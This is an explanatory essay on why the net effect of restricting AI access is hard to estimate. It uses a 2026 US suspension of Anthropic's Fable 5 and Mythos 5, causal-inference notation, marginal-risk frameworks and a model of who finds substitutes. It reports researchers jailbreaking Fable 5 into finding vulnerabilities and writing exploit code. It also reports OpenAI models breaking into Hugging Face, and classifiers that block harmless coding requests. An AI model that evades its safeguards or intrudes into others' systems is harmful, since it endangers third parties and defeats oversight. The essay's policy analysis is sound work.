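# Restricted and unrestricted access to AI: why the difference in outcomes is hard to estimate

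## What the comparison requires

An access restriction is a rule or decision that stops some people from using an AI system, delays their use, or blocks some of its functions. Governments and AI developers impose restrictions to prevent harm, such as cyberattacks that the system would make easier or cheaper, but each restriction also limits people who would have used the system well. To judge whether a restriction did more good than harm, an analyst has to compare what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the restriction. A US government order of June 2026 is a convenient first case because it began and ended on known dates.

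### The suspension of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive security work. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model and had let only a handful of organisations use it.

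The public had access to Fable 5 for three days. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 wherever they were, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the directive. The directive was the first known use of US export-control powers on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

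The government said it worried that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, meaning prompt them to get past their safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had induced Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that weaker models could do the same. The directive remains unpublished, and *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that the government disclosed no specific national-security finding.

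The government restored access in steps, first letting Anthropic return Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies on 26 June (Albergotti and Smith, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). Companies not on the approved list still faced licensing restrictions, and Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) quotes a free-speech lawyer who complained that no one knew how officials had chosen the list. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier works against the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

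Nobody can tell from the record alone whether the 19-day suspension prevented more harm than it caused. Nobody could use Fable 5 through Anthropic's service during that time, so the absence of misuse there is no evidence that any was coming. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received no report of a jailbreak that led to a harmful result, but that is also weak evidence, because the model had been public for only three days and a successful attacker was unlikely to report it. The losses are just as hard to estimate, because there is no record of the vulnerabilities that security teams would have found with Mythos 5 in the second half of June.

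More disclosure would help somewhat. Usage data from the three days before the order might show how many people tried to get past the classifiers and how far they got, but it would not show what they would have done in the following weeks or whether they found another tool. The two parties who know most also have a stake in the answer, since Anthropic wanted its product back on sale and the government had an order to defend.

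### Kinds of restriction

The government's order applied to a product that Anthropic had already restricted. Fable 5 is a hosted model, which means that it runs on servers that the company controls and users reach it through an app or a programming interface (an API). *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) explains that the host of a model can monitor traffic, cap the number of requests and block a user at any time. Fable 5's classifiers passed most requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. At launch Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and admitted that some of the diverted requests were harmless.

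Vetting restricts who can use a model rather than which topics it covers. Only approved organisations could use Mythos 5, which had cybersecurity functions that the public version did not offer. In a staged release, a developer starts with a few users and adds more as it learns more or as its safeguards improve. OpenAI did something similar on 26 June, when it delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and first gave the model to a small group of vetted partners.

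To block users by country, nationality or age, a developer needs a way to check that trait. Without one, a block can also affect people it wasn't aimed at. The June directive was aimed at foreign nationals, but Americans lost access to the models too, so its actual effects differ from those of the rule as written.

Finally, a developer can withhold a model's weights, the trained model's numerical parameters. If it publishes them (as "open weights"), anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model unmonitored, and the developer cannot recall it. Anthropic had kept the weights of both its models, which is why a letter to one company could end nearly all use of them. But publication does not give everyone access. Solaiman and colleagues calculate that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, on one's own machines takes at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors,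 not counting servers. Renting hardware is easier, but many people would still never run the model themselves.

The kind of restriction also affects what data researchers can get. A company can switch hosted access off and on again, which produces data from both states, even if that data is messy. Released weights can't be recalled, so researchers can't observe a return to restricted access.

### Two outcomes, one of them missing

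Statisticians have a standard notation for this problem. Rubin developed it in a series of papers in the 1970s, and Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called it "Rubin's model". Take some unit that a restriction may or may not affect: a person, a company, a country. Let Y(1) be the outcome for that unit with the restriction and Y(0) the outcome without it. Both are potential outcomes, defined before anyone knows which will come about. The effect of the restriction on the unit is

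Y(1) − Y(0).

An observer can see only one of the two outcomes, because the restriction is either in force or it isn't. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. For the United States in June 2026, an observer can see at least part of Y(1), the outcome with the restriction, but not Y(0), the outcome if Fable 5 had stayed online.

One way around the problem is to assume that things would otherwise have stayed the same. In Holland's example, a person flicks a switch, the room lights up, and the person concludes that the switch did it, assuming the room would otherwise have stayed dark. That conclusion would be much weaker if the light had been going on and off by itself all evening. AI was similarly unstable in the summer of 2026, with new models arriving within weeks of one another and OpenAI holding back a rival on the day that Mythos 5 partly returned. Comparing late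 June with early June would include the effects of these changes as well as those of the order. The method also requires that earlier exposure not affect later results. Exposure to a model that finds software flaws does affect them, since a flaw that a team patched on 11 June stayed patched on 13 June.

The alternative is to average over many units, which is how a drug trial works. Suppose that 2,000 patients enter a trial and a lottery sends half of them to the drug and half to a placebo. In the drug group 80 die, in the placebo group 120. (The numbers are invented.) Nobody can say which survivors owe their lives to the drug, because each patient has only one observed outcome. But chance alone formed the groups, so the placebo group's death rate is a fair estimate of what the drug group's rate would have been. The average effect is four fewer deaths per 100 patients. In symbols, with 1 now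 standing for the drug, the trial estimates

E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)],

where E means the average over all patients. Half of the patients supply information about the first average and the other half about the second. The trial never recovers any one patient's missing outcome, and it doesn't have to.

The United States issued the directive in June 2026 as a national order, so researchers cannot average outcomes across many restricted and unrestricted units. Other countries might have served as a comparison group if they had kept access, but Anthropic's shutdown covered them too. There is therefore one observation of Y(1) for the whole world and none of Y(0).

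A government lottery that gave Fable 5 to a random half of the people who want it would measure what access does for those who have it, but it would miss most of the harm the restriction was meant to prevent. The victim of a cyberattack is someone other than the attacker, and may be in either half or outside the trial. Benefits spill over too, since a software maker that fixes a reported flaw fixes it for all its customers. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the effect of a policy only if one unit's outcome does not depend on the treatment that other units receive. This condition is part of what Rubin calls the stable unit treatment value assumption, and AI misuse violates it almost by definition.

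Time is a further obstacle. Rubin (2008), in *For Objective Causal Inference, Design Trumps Analysis*, prefers randomised experiments where they are feasible, but acknowledges that their answers may come too late for an impending decision. The Commerce Department, for example, acted three days after the release.

Averaging can still answer parts of the question. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed individual software developers through the suspension and found that the share of their code changes accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5, a difference that was not statistically significant. This result estimates one benefit for one group of users and does not cover the attacks that led to the order.

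### The net effect and what it leaves open

The pieces fit together in a short equation:

net effect = harm averted − benefits lost − harms moved elsewhere or newly caused.

A positive result means that the restriction did more good than harm. If Y stands for all benefits minus all harms, the net effect is Y(1) − Y(0), split into terms that different people can study with different methods. Each term is still a difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, and the latter cannot be observed. Even a perfect count of attacks during a suspension therefore gives only one of the two quantities needed to calculate the first term.

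For June 2026, harm averted would be attacks by people who would have got past Fable 5's safeguards and could not have done the same damage with another tool. Benefits lost include ordinary coding and research, and at least two weeks of defensive work for the organisations that had Mythos 5. Anthropic had also claimed at launch that Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug design about tenfold for its own protein specialists. That is a vendor's figure for its own staff, but if it is roughly right, even a short interruption caused some loss. The last term covers users, honest or not, who moved to a model with weaker safeguards, and companies whose automated systems broke because they called a model that was no longer available.

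Before estimating the difference, researchers need to specify whose gains and losses count (the population), which gains and losses count (the outcomes), what the restriction is compared with (the baseline), and up to what date (the horizon). These choices can determine whether the result is a net gain or a net loss, as an invented example shows. A country blocks an AI model for all users at home and abroad. Some attackers find a less effective substitute and turn to easier targets in other countries. The figures are in millions of dollars.

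| | World with the restriction | World without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits at home | 150 | 190 | −40 |
| Harms at home | 20 | 100 | −80 |
| **Benefits minus harms, at home** | **130** | **90** | **+40** |
| Benefits abroad | 60 | 120 | −60 |
| Harms abroad | 40 | 30 | +10 |
| **Benefits minus harms, abroad** | **20** | **90** | **−70** |
| **Benefits minus harms, everyone** | **150** | **180** | **−30** |

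An analyst who works for the country's government counts only its residents. For them, the restriction averted 80 in harm and removed 40 in benefits, so its net effect is +40 and the analyst judges it a success. A colleague who counts everyone starts with the same 80 in averted harm, subtracts 100 in lost benefits and 10 for the harm that moved abroad, and gets −30. Both calculations are correct, and both analysts have the whole table, including the column for the world that did not happen, which no real analyst has. More data would not settle their disagreement, which is about whom to count. The same dispute can arise over the June directive, because the government justified it by US national security while its burdens fell on users around the world.

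The estimate also depends on which outcomes are counted and over what period. An analyst who counts only security breaches will miss any harm from delayed research, however long the delay. A count that stops on 1 July, when Fable 5 returned, leaves out both the misuse the new classifier may have prevented since then and the harmless requests it has blocked.

The last requirement is a baseline. Holland stressed that the effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause, and the June order has several possible baselines. Fable 5 might have stayed online unchanged, Anthropic might have trained its new classifier while the model kept running, or the company might have withdrawn the model voluntarily. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had asked for a voluntary withdrawal. The order changed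 very little compared with a voluntary withdrawal of the same length, but compared with an unchanged Fable 5, it accounts for everything that people lost or were spared in those 19 days.

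## Choosing the world to compare against

The June order has several possible baselines because the government, Anthropic and the people who lost access could each have acted differently. An attacker or a security team that cannot use one model turns to something else, and how much a restriction achieves depends largely on how good that substitute is.

### What people fall back on

Suppose that releasing a model would lead to 100 units of harm over the following year, and that its developer withholds it. Some of that harm will happen anyway, because attackers will use other tools. The table gives invented figures for how much, under five assumptions about what those tools are.

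| What attackers have instead | Harm over the year | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|
| No AI and no web search | 10 | 90 |
| Web search only | 25 | 75 |
| Last year's AI models | 60 | 40 |
| Last year's models for six months, then this model | 80 | 20 |
| A rival's current model | 97 | 3 |

In the fourth row, the developer only delays the release, so attackers spend half the year with weaker tools (30 units of harm) and half with the model (50 units). The right-hand column shows the model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Withholding the model prevents most of the harm or almost none of it, depending on the row.

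The rows suit different questions. Web search, or no computer help at all, is the right comparison for estimating how AI as a whole has changed the risk of cyberattacks. But few attackers in 2026 have nothing better than a search engine, so those comparisons overstate what a developer achieves by withholding one more model. Last year's models are the right comparison if the new one is well ahead of everything else available, and a rival's model is the right one if the same attackers can use it. The fourth row fits a staged release, where the result depends on how soon a substitute arrives.

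*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) adds two more possible baselines, human performance on the same task and the company's own previous model. The previous model is convenient because the company can test both versions itself. But if a rival is already ahead, the previous model is a poor guide to what attackers would do.

An analyst has to measure harms and benefits against the same alternative world. If attackers can easily switch to a rival's model, so can most honest users, and the restriction then prevents little harm and sacrifices little benefit. Almost any restriction will look bad if the analyst measures the harm it prevents against a world with rivals' current models, but the benefits it sacrifices against a world with no AI at all. Swapping the two worlds will make almost any restriction look good.

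### The framework of Kapoor and colleagues

Marginal risk is older than the AI debate. European transport regulators, for example, have a principle that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. For AI, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a method. They wrote during a dispute over open weights, and asked how far open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. Their framework has six steps, which they tried out on the automated search for software vulnerabilities:

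1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, who would commit it, and with what resources. Here individual hackers, small groups or states use a model to look for flaws in software.
2. Establish the existing risk. Attackers had automated tools long before language models, such as "fuzzers", which bombard a program with odd inputs until it fails.
3. Establish the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything.
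4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The researchers knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability detection with an open model.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against any new risk. Language models can help here too, for instance by extending what a fuzzer covers.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

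"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" found that open models added little risk in vulnerability detection but a great deal in the creation of sexual images without the subject's consent. Users can adapt an open image model to a specific person, non-experts can then use the adapted version, and the developer's guardrails are easy to remove. The finding on vulnerability detection dates from February 2024 and depends on the assumptions in the sixth step of the paper's framework, so it is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

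Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier misuse studies against the six steps and found that six of them had incomplete analyses. Four, on targeted phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, gave no evidence of marginal risk. The biological weapons study showed that open models can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but that information is also on the public internet. The studies' findings can still be correct, since a researcher can show that a model writes persuasive phishing emails without showing whether phishers need the model to write them.

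The framework allows hypothetical baselines. An analyst can compare open weights with access through a company's servers, but must then examine how well the company's safeguards work instead of assuming that they do. The framework's creators acknowledge that it offers no way to weigh the risk of a release against its benefits, ignores what people lose when a developer does not release a model, and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. In the net-effect equation, it helps estimate only the harm averted.

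### How developers and governments use marginal risk

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published frameworks for managing severe AI risks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. Meta's framework goes furthest, since a Meta model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, this rule means that two equally dangerous models on the market would each keep the other below the threshold.

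OpenAI added its version in April 2025, in the second edition of its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the safeguards that different capabilities require. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the situation has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise. Its safeguards must still be more protective than the other developer's. According to Fortune (2025), this means OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium".

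Governments have been less explicit. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, seems to let companies compare their models with open ones when they assess security risks. Williams and colleagues could not tell whether it also allows this for safety risks, such as misuse by customers. The US government has not published its June directive, so outsiders cannot know whether officials compared Fable 5 with anything.

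After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, partly because governments had no agreed standard for when to act. One of the four proposed criteria, "capability gain", is a measure of marginal risk, meaning how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. The others are the number of different attacks the jailbreak works for, the effort needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could find it.

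### The bypass report behind the June directive

Anthropic defended Fable 5 with a marginal-risk argument. It tested whether weaker models could do what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Many could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year, could produce the one exploit demonstration in the Amazon report. If this is right, attackers could already get everything the Amazon technique offered from models the directive did not cover, and suspending Fable 5 prevented no harm from that technique.

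Anthropic had an interest in the result, however, and it chose the models and ran the test itself. It also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But this endorsement is second-hand, and it concerns the safeguards, not the claim that weaker models match what Fable 5 did. Anthropic's post gives no success rates, so a model that finds a flaw at once and one that needs fifty attempts would both count as able to find it. An independent group could check the claim fairly easily by running the Amazon prompts on the same models and publishing how often each succeeds.

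Even a perfect replication would cover only what the Amazon researchers got out of the model. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model. By that account, the capability behind Fable 5's safeguards would pose a large marginal risk if attackers could reach it. Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, but also that it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust. An official could accept every result in Anthropic's comparison and still worry that a narrow bypass within days of release made a broad one more likely. Settling that would require an estimate of how likely a broad bypass was, which tests of weaker models cannot provide.

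When Anthropic's new classifier blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities. Blocking the Amazon technique therefore prevents very little of the harm that the report described. Anthropic still blocks such requests to maintain what it calls a safety margin. The classifiers stop many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past them still doesn't reach anything dangerous. This is a sensible reason, but the benefit depends on future jailbreaks that the margin might contain, while users are already having requests wrongly flagged.

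### A rising baseline

Fable 5 was one release in a long series, and a comparison with the latest available models starts afresh each time. Suppose that each of ten releases adds 5% to the risk that existed just before it. Each developer reports, correctly, that its model makes only a small difference. After all ten, risk stands at

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

times its original level, an increase of 63%. The steps also grow in absolute terms. If risk starts at 100 units, the first release adds 5 units and the tenth nearly 8. By the fifteenth release, risk has more than doubled.

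Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic, and report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep". Insensitive tests can make the problem worse. A company whose tests can detect only increases of 20% or more will report no measurable change for each of ten 5% increases.

Each of the ten developers has calculated its own increase correctly. If earlier models cannot be withdrawn, the tenth developer can prevent only the tenth increase. But ten small increases can add up to an unacceptable total. Comparing against a fixed baseline, such as the models available in 2023, shows that total, although it would be unfair to blame the tenth developer for all of it. A regulator needs the latest increase to judge the newest release, and the total to judge whether the series has gone too far.

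### Three equivalent models

The comparison with rivals also fails when attackers could use any one of several developers' models to cause the same harm. Suppose A, B and C have equivalent models, and attackers need only one of them to do 90 units of damage. How much damage A prevents by restricting its model depends on whether B and C restrict theirs.

| Who else restricts | Harm if A releases | Harm if A restricts | Averted by A |
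|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| B only | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| B and C | 90 | 0 | 90 |

If all three developers release their models, each can truthfully say that its own restriction would avert nothing. A regulator who adds up the three statements gets zero, yet if all three restrict, they avert 90 units of harm. If the joint restriction also deprives honest users of 60 units of benefit, the net effect is still +30. But no developer has a reason to restrict alone, because it would lose customers to the other two and attackers would switch to their models as well.

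Courts also face this problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can say that its precautions would not have saved him. Some courts would drop the usual "but for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, and hold every owner liable. A court can do that because it assigns responsibility, but an analyst who estimates effects cannot credit each AI developer with the full 90 units, since the credits would add up to 270. Crediting each with 30 would give the correct total, but no single developer's restriction averts 30 units in any row of the table.

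Anthropic rewrote its policy on catastrophic risk to address this problem. Earlier versions committed the company to bring its own models' absolute risk down to acceptable levels whatever others did, although from 2024 they allowed an exception if rivals lacked equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone. For models that could help experts build new kinds of biological weapon, for example, Anthropic promises to apply its existing protections to a wider set of uses. The much stricter recommendation for the industry is that developers should show that even well-resourced groups would be unlikely to get round the safeguards or steal the weights.

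An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to delaying a highly capable model, roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress into one, in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a significant lead and cannot yet show that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic has yet to match them. In the three-developer example, these are the two situations in which a restriction has its full effect, because either nobody else has the model or everyone else already restricts theirs. Anthropic does not promise to delay if at least one rival has a comparable model and weak safeguards. The July 2026 version of the policy also says the company would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, which leaves the decision to its judgement.

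OpenAI's framework, by contrast, applies its safeguards by default, and a rival's conduct can only loosen them. OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival, so it cannot become the least protective developer, but it could still lower its safeguards most of the way to a careless competitor's level. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, so the clause may not stay in this form.

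The zero in the first row also depends on attackers treating the three models as interchangeable. According to Williams and colleagues, this requires that attackers know the less protected model exists, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. The researchers doubt the first two conditions and think the last is unlikely to hold. If any condition fails, a developer that acts alone does prevent some harm.

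The example doesn't apply to accidents. If a model gives dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, whatever rivals sell. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second one like it roughly doubles the chance that at least one escapes. A laboratory that stops its own system from attacking outsiders prevents that attack even if every competitor carries on. OpenAI's pauses mostly concern risks of this kind. After its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the company paused two weeks of training and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company was holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

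### Relative or absolute limits

The case for marginal risk is that it addresses the decision a developer faces. If attackers would do the same damage with another tool, withholding a model gives up its benefits without reducing the damage. Relative risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk, because a tester can give two models the same task. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to calculate their absolute probability with confidence.

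A company that compares itself with a rival needs to know what the rival's model can do and how well its safeguards work. It may not fully know what its own model can do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it was still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold for stronger protections, and applied them as a precaution. Rivals keep some safeguards confidential, and a company that would save money by finding them weak is a poor judge of them. If it underestimates them, it lowers its own protections because of a risk that the rival's model did not pose.

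An absolute threshold, such as OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, avoids this. A model reaches that level if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. This definition, from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, doesn't refer to any other company's model. Astra met it in September, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the designation requires stronger safeguards. An absolute threshold also stays the same as the baseline rises, and outsiders can check whether the company kept to it.

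Anthropic replies in its policy that fixed limits can backfire when only some developers keep them. If a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The argument has some force, but Anthropic acknowledged in the same passage that this situation had not yet arisen, and any company that wants to continue can make the same argument about its rivals. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the strongest version of the argument, in which one company considers a model too dangerous to publish as open weights, but another publishes one like it after minimal evaluation, and nobody can then recall it.

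The two measures can be used together. Anthropic must now publish regular risk reports that state the absolute risk of its models, even where it thinks its own contribution is small. If it relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead while risk across the industry is high, it must compare its safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it did to encourage regulation. When the marginal risk argument plays a major role, the board and an oversight trust must also approve it. These rules make the argument more visible, but Anthropic still judges its own contribution.

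A developer has to take its rivals' behaviour as given, but a government regulator can bind all the developers in its jurisdiction at once, and so move from the first row of the table to the joint restriction. Companies have begun to ask for something similar. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed common standards so that firms which take more precautions are not at a competitive disadvantage. The proposal leaves open how the standards would be enforced. It would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories' scores are hard to compare. A joint restriction needs a measure that works across companies, because otherwise each company could claim that its model falls below the limit.

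## Who a restriction delays, and for how long

Even a restriction that binds every developer in one country becomes much less effective once someone elsewhere publishes an equivalent model. Until then, it delays some people longer than others. A foreign intelligence service that loses access can steal the weights, train its own model or pay a middleman for an account. Someone with a grudge and no technical skill may have no alternative, and a hospital's security team may have to wait for a product that its lawyers will approve.

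*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of these differences. The concern behind the model is that attackers with money and skill may find substitutes sooner than ordinary defenders do, so a restriction would delay the defenders for longer.

### Three groups and four policies

Commey considers a laboratory that has already trained an AI model useful for both attack and defence. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for substitutes if the laboratory refuses them access. Opportunistic misusers act only when access is cheap and easy. Defenders are the many people who maintain software and protect networks. Each additional defender helps because they look after different programs in different places.

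The laboratory chooses among four policies:

- **Controlled access:** it hosts the model and decides who may use it.
- **Defender-first window:** it gives selected defenders early access, then publishes the weights with safeguards on a set date.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** it publishes the weights at once, with default safeguards.
- **Minimally restricted open weights:** it publishes them at once with almost no safeguards.

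Commey assumes that default safeguards deter only opportunistic misusers, because skilled users can remove them, and that the safeguards also hinder some legitimate work.

Under controlled access, adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute at a random time, adversaries at a rate of λS per year and defenders at λD. Each rate is constant, so a group that has searched for a year without success is no closer to finding one than it was on the first day, and the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's baseline sets λS at 0.95 and λD at 0.70, which gives average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. All values in the baseline are illustrative assumptions.

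Each rate is the sum of the rates for several routes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the adversaries' rate of 0.95 consists of 0.50 from rival releases, 0.25 from theft and 0.20 from accounts bought through intermediaries. If the laboratory made theft impossible, the rate would fall to 0.70 and the adversaries would wait as long as the defenders. In Commey's model, a group also searches harder when access is worth more to it, so adversaries may be quickest to replace the capabilities that a government most wants to keep from them.

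### Discounted access

Commey gives later access less weight. A moment t years from now counts e^(−ρt) times as much as the present, where ρ is the discount rate. At the baseline rate of 0.35, the weight halves about every two years. Whether later effects should count for less is partly an ethical question.

By time t, a group has found a substitute with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Multiplying this by the weight and adding up over the whole future gives the group's discounted access under a restriction:

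A = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) (1 − e^(−λt)) dt = 1/ρ − 1/(λ + ρ) = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

The first term in the middle expression, 1/ρ, is the value of having access from the first day, which is 1/0.35, or about 2.86 discounted years. The second term, 1/(λ + ρ), is the part of that value lost to the restriction. The table gives rounded baseline figures for both.

| Group | Rate | Access under restriction | Access lost |
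|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 2.09 | 0.77 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.90 | 0.95 |
| People who never find a substitute | 0 | 0 | 2.86 |

The adversaries are about 0.18 discounted years ahead of the defenders. A rises with λ, so whichever group finds substitutes faster always has an advantage. The last row is a limiting case for opportunistic misusers. Commey models their harm as a steady flow instead of giving them a rate, but notes that they usually have even fewer substitutes than defenders.

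The restriction can reduce harm despite the adversary advantage, because it still takes 0.77 discounted years of access away from adversaries. Whether that outweighs the 0.95 years defenders lose depends on what each group does with a year of access. If a year of adversary access causes 10 units of harm and a year of defender access prevents 6 (invented figures again), the restriction averts 7.7 units of harm and keeps defenders from preventing 5.7, for a net reduction of 2. The calculation leaves out opportunistic misusers, whom the restriction may shut out entirely, and any lasting loss from publishing weights that nobody can recall.

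### What release adds by a given date

A government often has a nearer date in mind than "the whole future". Suppose it wants to know how much capability an immediate release would add to each group by the end of next year. If the model is worth q to a group, and the group would have found a substitute by time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt), release adds

q · e^(−λt).

A group's gain from release is the model's usefulness to that group times the chance that the group would otherwise still be without one. At the baseline rates, if the model is equally useful to both groups, release adds 0.39 units for adversaries and 0.50 for defenders after one year. Commey's baseline makes the model somewhat more useful to adversaries (1.10, against 0.95 for defenders), which narrows the gap to 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders.

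Release can easily help adversaries more than defenders. In a counterexample from Commey, the model is equally useful to both, but adversaries find substitutes at a rate of λS = 0.2 and defenders at λD = 1.5. After a year, release adds 0.819 units to adversaries and only 0.223 to defenders, who would mostly have found a substitute anyway. This difference in rates may be realistic where the best substitute is a rival's hosted model, because a known security company can open an account there while the rival tries to keep criminals out. In another of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes faster, at a rate of 2 against 0.5, but the model is five times as useful to them as to defenders, so release adds 0.677 units to adversaries and 0.607 to defenders.

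Opportunistic misusers with no substitutes gain the full q from release, whenever it happens. So even when defenders gain more than sophisticated adversaries, the people who gain the most may be those who could do little harm before.

### Where release overtakes control

The case for control always weakens when adversaries find substitutes for the restricted AI model faster. Under release they have the AI model from the start, so the rate of substitution makes no difference, but under control a higher rate lets them do more of the same harm despite the restriction. Commey finds the rate at which the two policies are equally good, using a simplified version of the mathematical model in which harm rises in proportion to access.

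Let K be the total discounted harm that sophisticated adversaries would do with permanent access. Let G be the amount by which control beats release if they would never find a substitute. Then θ = G/K, and the threshold is

λS* = ρθ / (1 − θ).

If access is restricted, adversaries have a substitute during a share λS/(λS + ρ) of the discounted future, which is 73% at the baseline. Release is better once that share exceeds θ. If K is 100 and G is 40, this happens when λS is above 0.23 a year, meaning that adversaries would take less than about 4.3 years on average to find a substitute. If G is 80, they would have to find one within about eight and a half months on average.

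G includes every other difference between the two policies, such as opportunistic misuse, the work of defenders and irreversible losses. If these make G larger than K, control is better however quickly adversaries find substitutes, so there is no threshold. There is also no threshold if release would be better even against adversaries who never found a substitute.

If a state already has an equivalent model, a restriction can be justified only by the other misuse and lasting losses it prevents. Commey weighs these against the attacks that defenders could have stopped with access, and its other benefits. An official who says "China already has this" has addressed only one of the three groups.

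### The simulations

To compare all four policies, Commey used a curved damage function, so that a large gap between attackers' and defenders' capabilities does disproportionately more harm than a small one. Commey also used a computer to find the best length for the defender-first window, up to two years. Commey ran the comparison at the baseline and then at 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, spread evenly over ranges chosen in advance.

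| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of the 2,048 points where it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The welfare units have no meaning outside the model, so only the differences matter. At the baseline, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores slightly higher than the alternatives. This length is close to the two-year maximum, and Commey warns against reading it as a recommendation. Such a window gives the chosen defenders a real head start only if they deploy their protections before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights are released.

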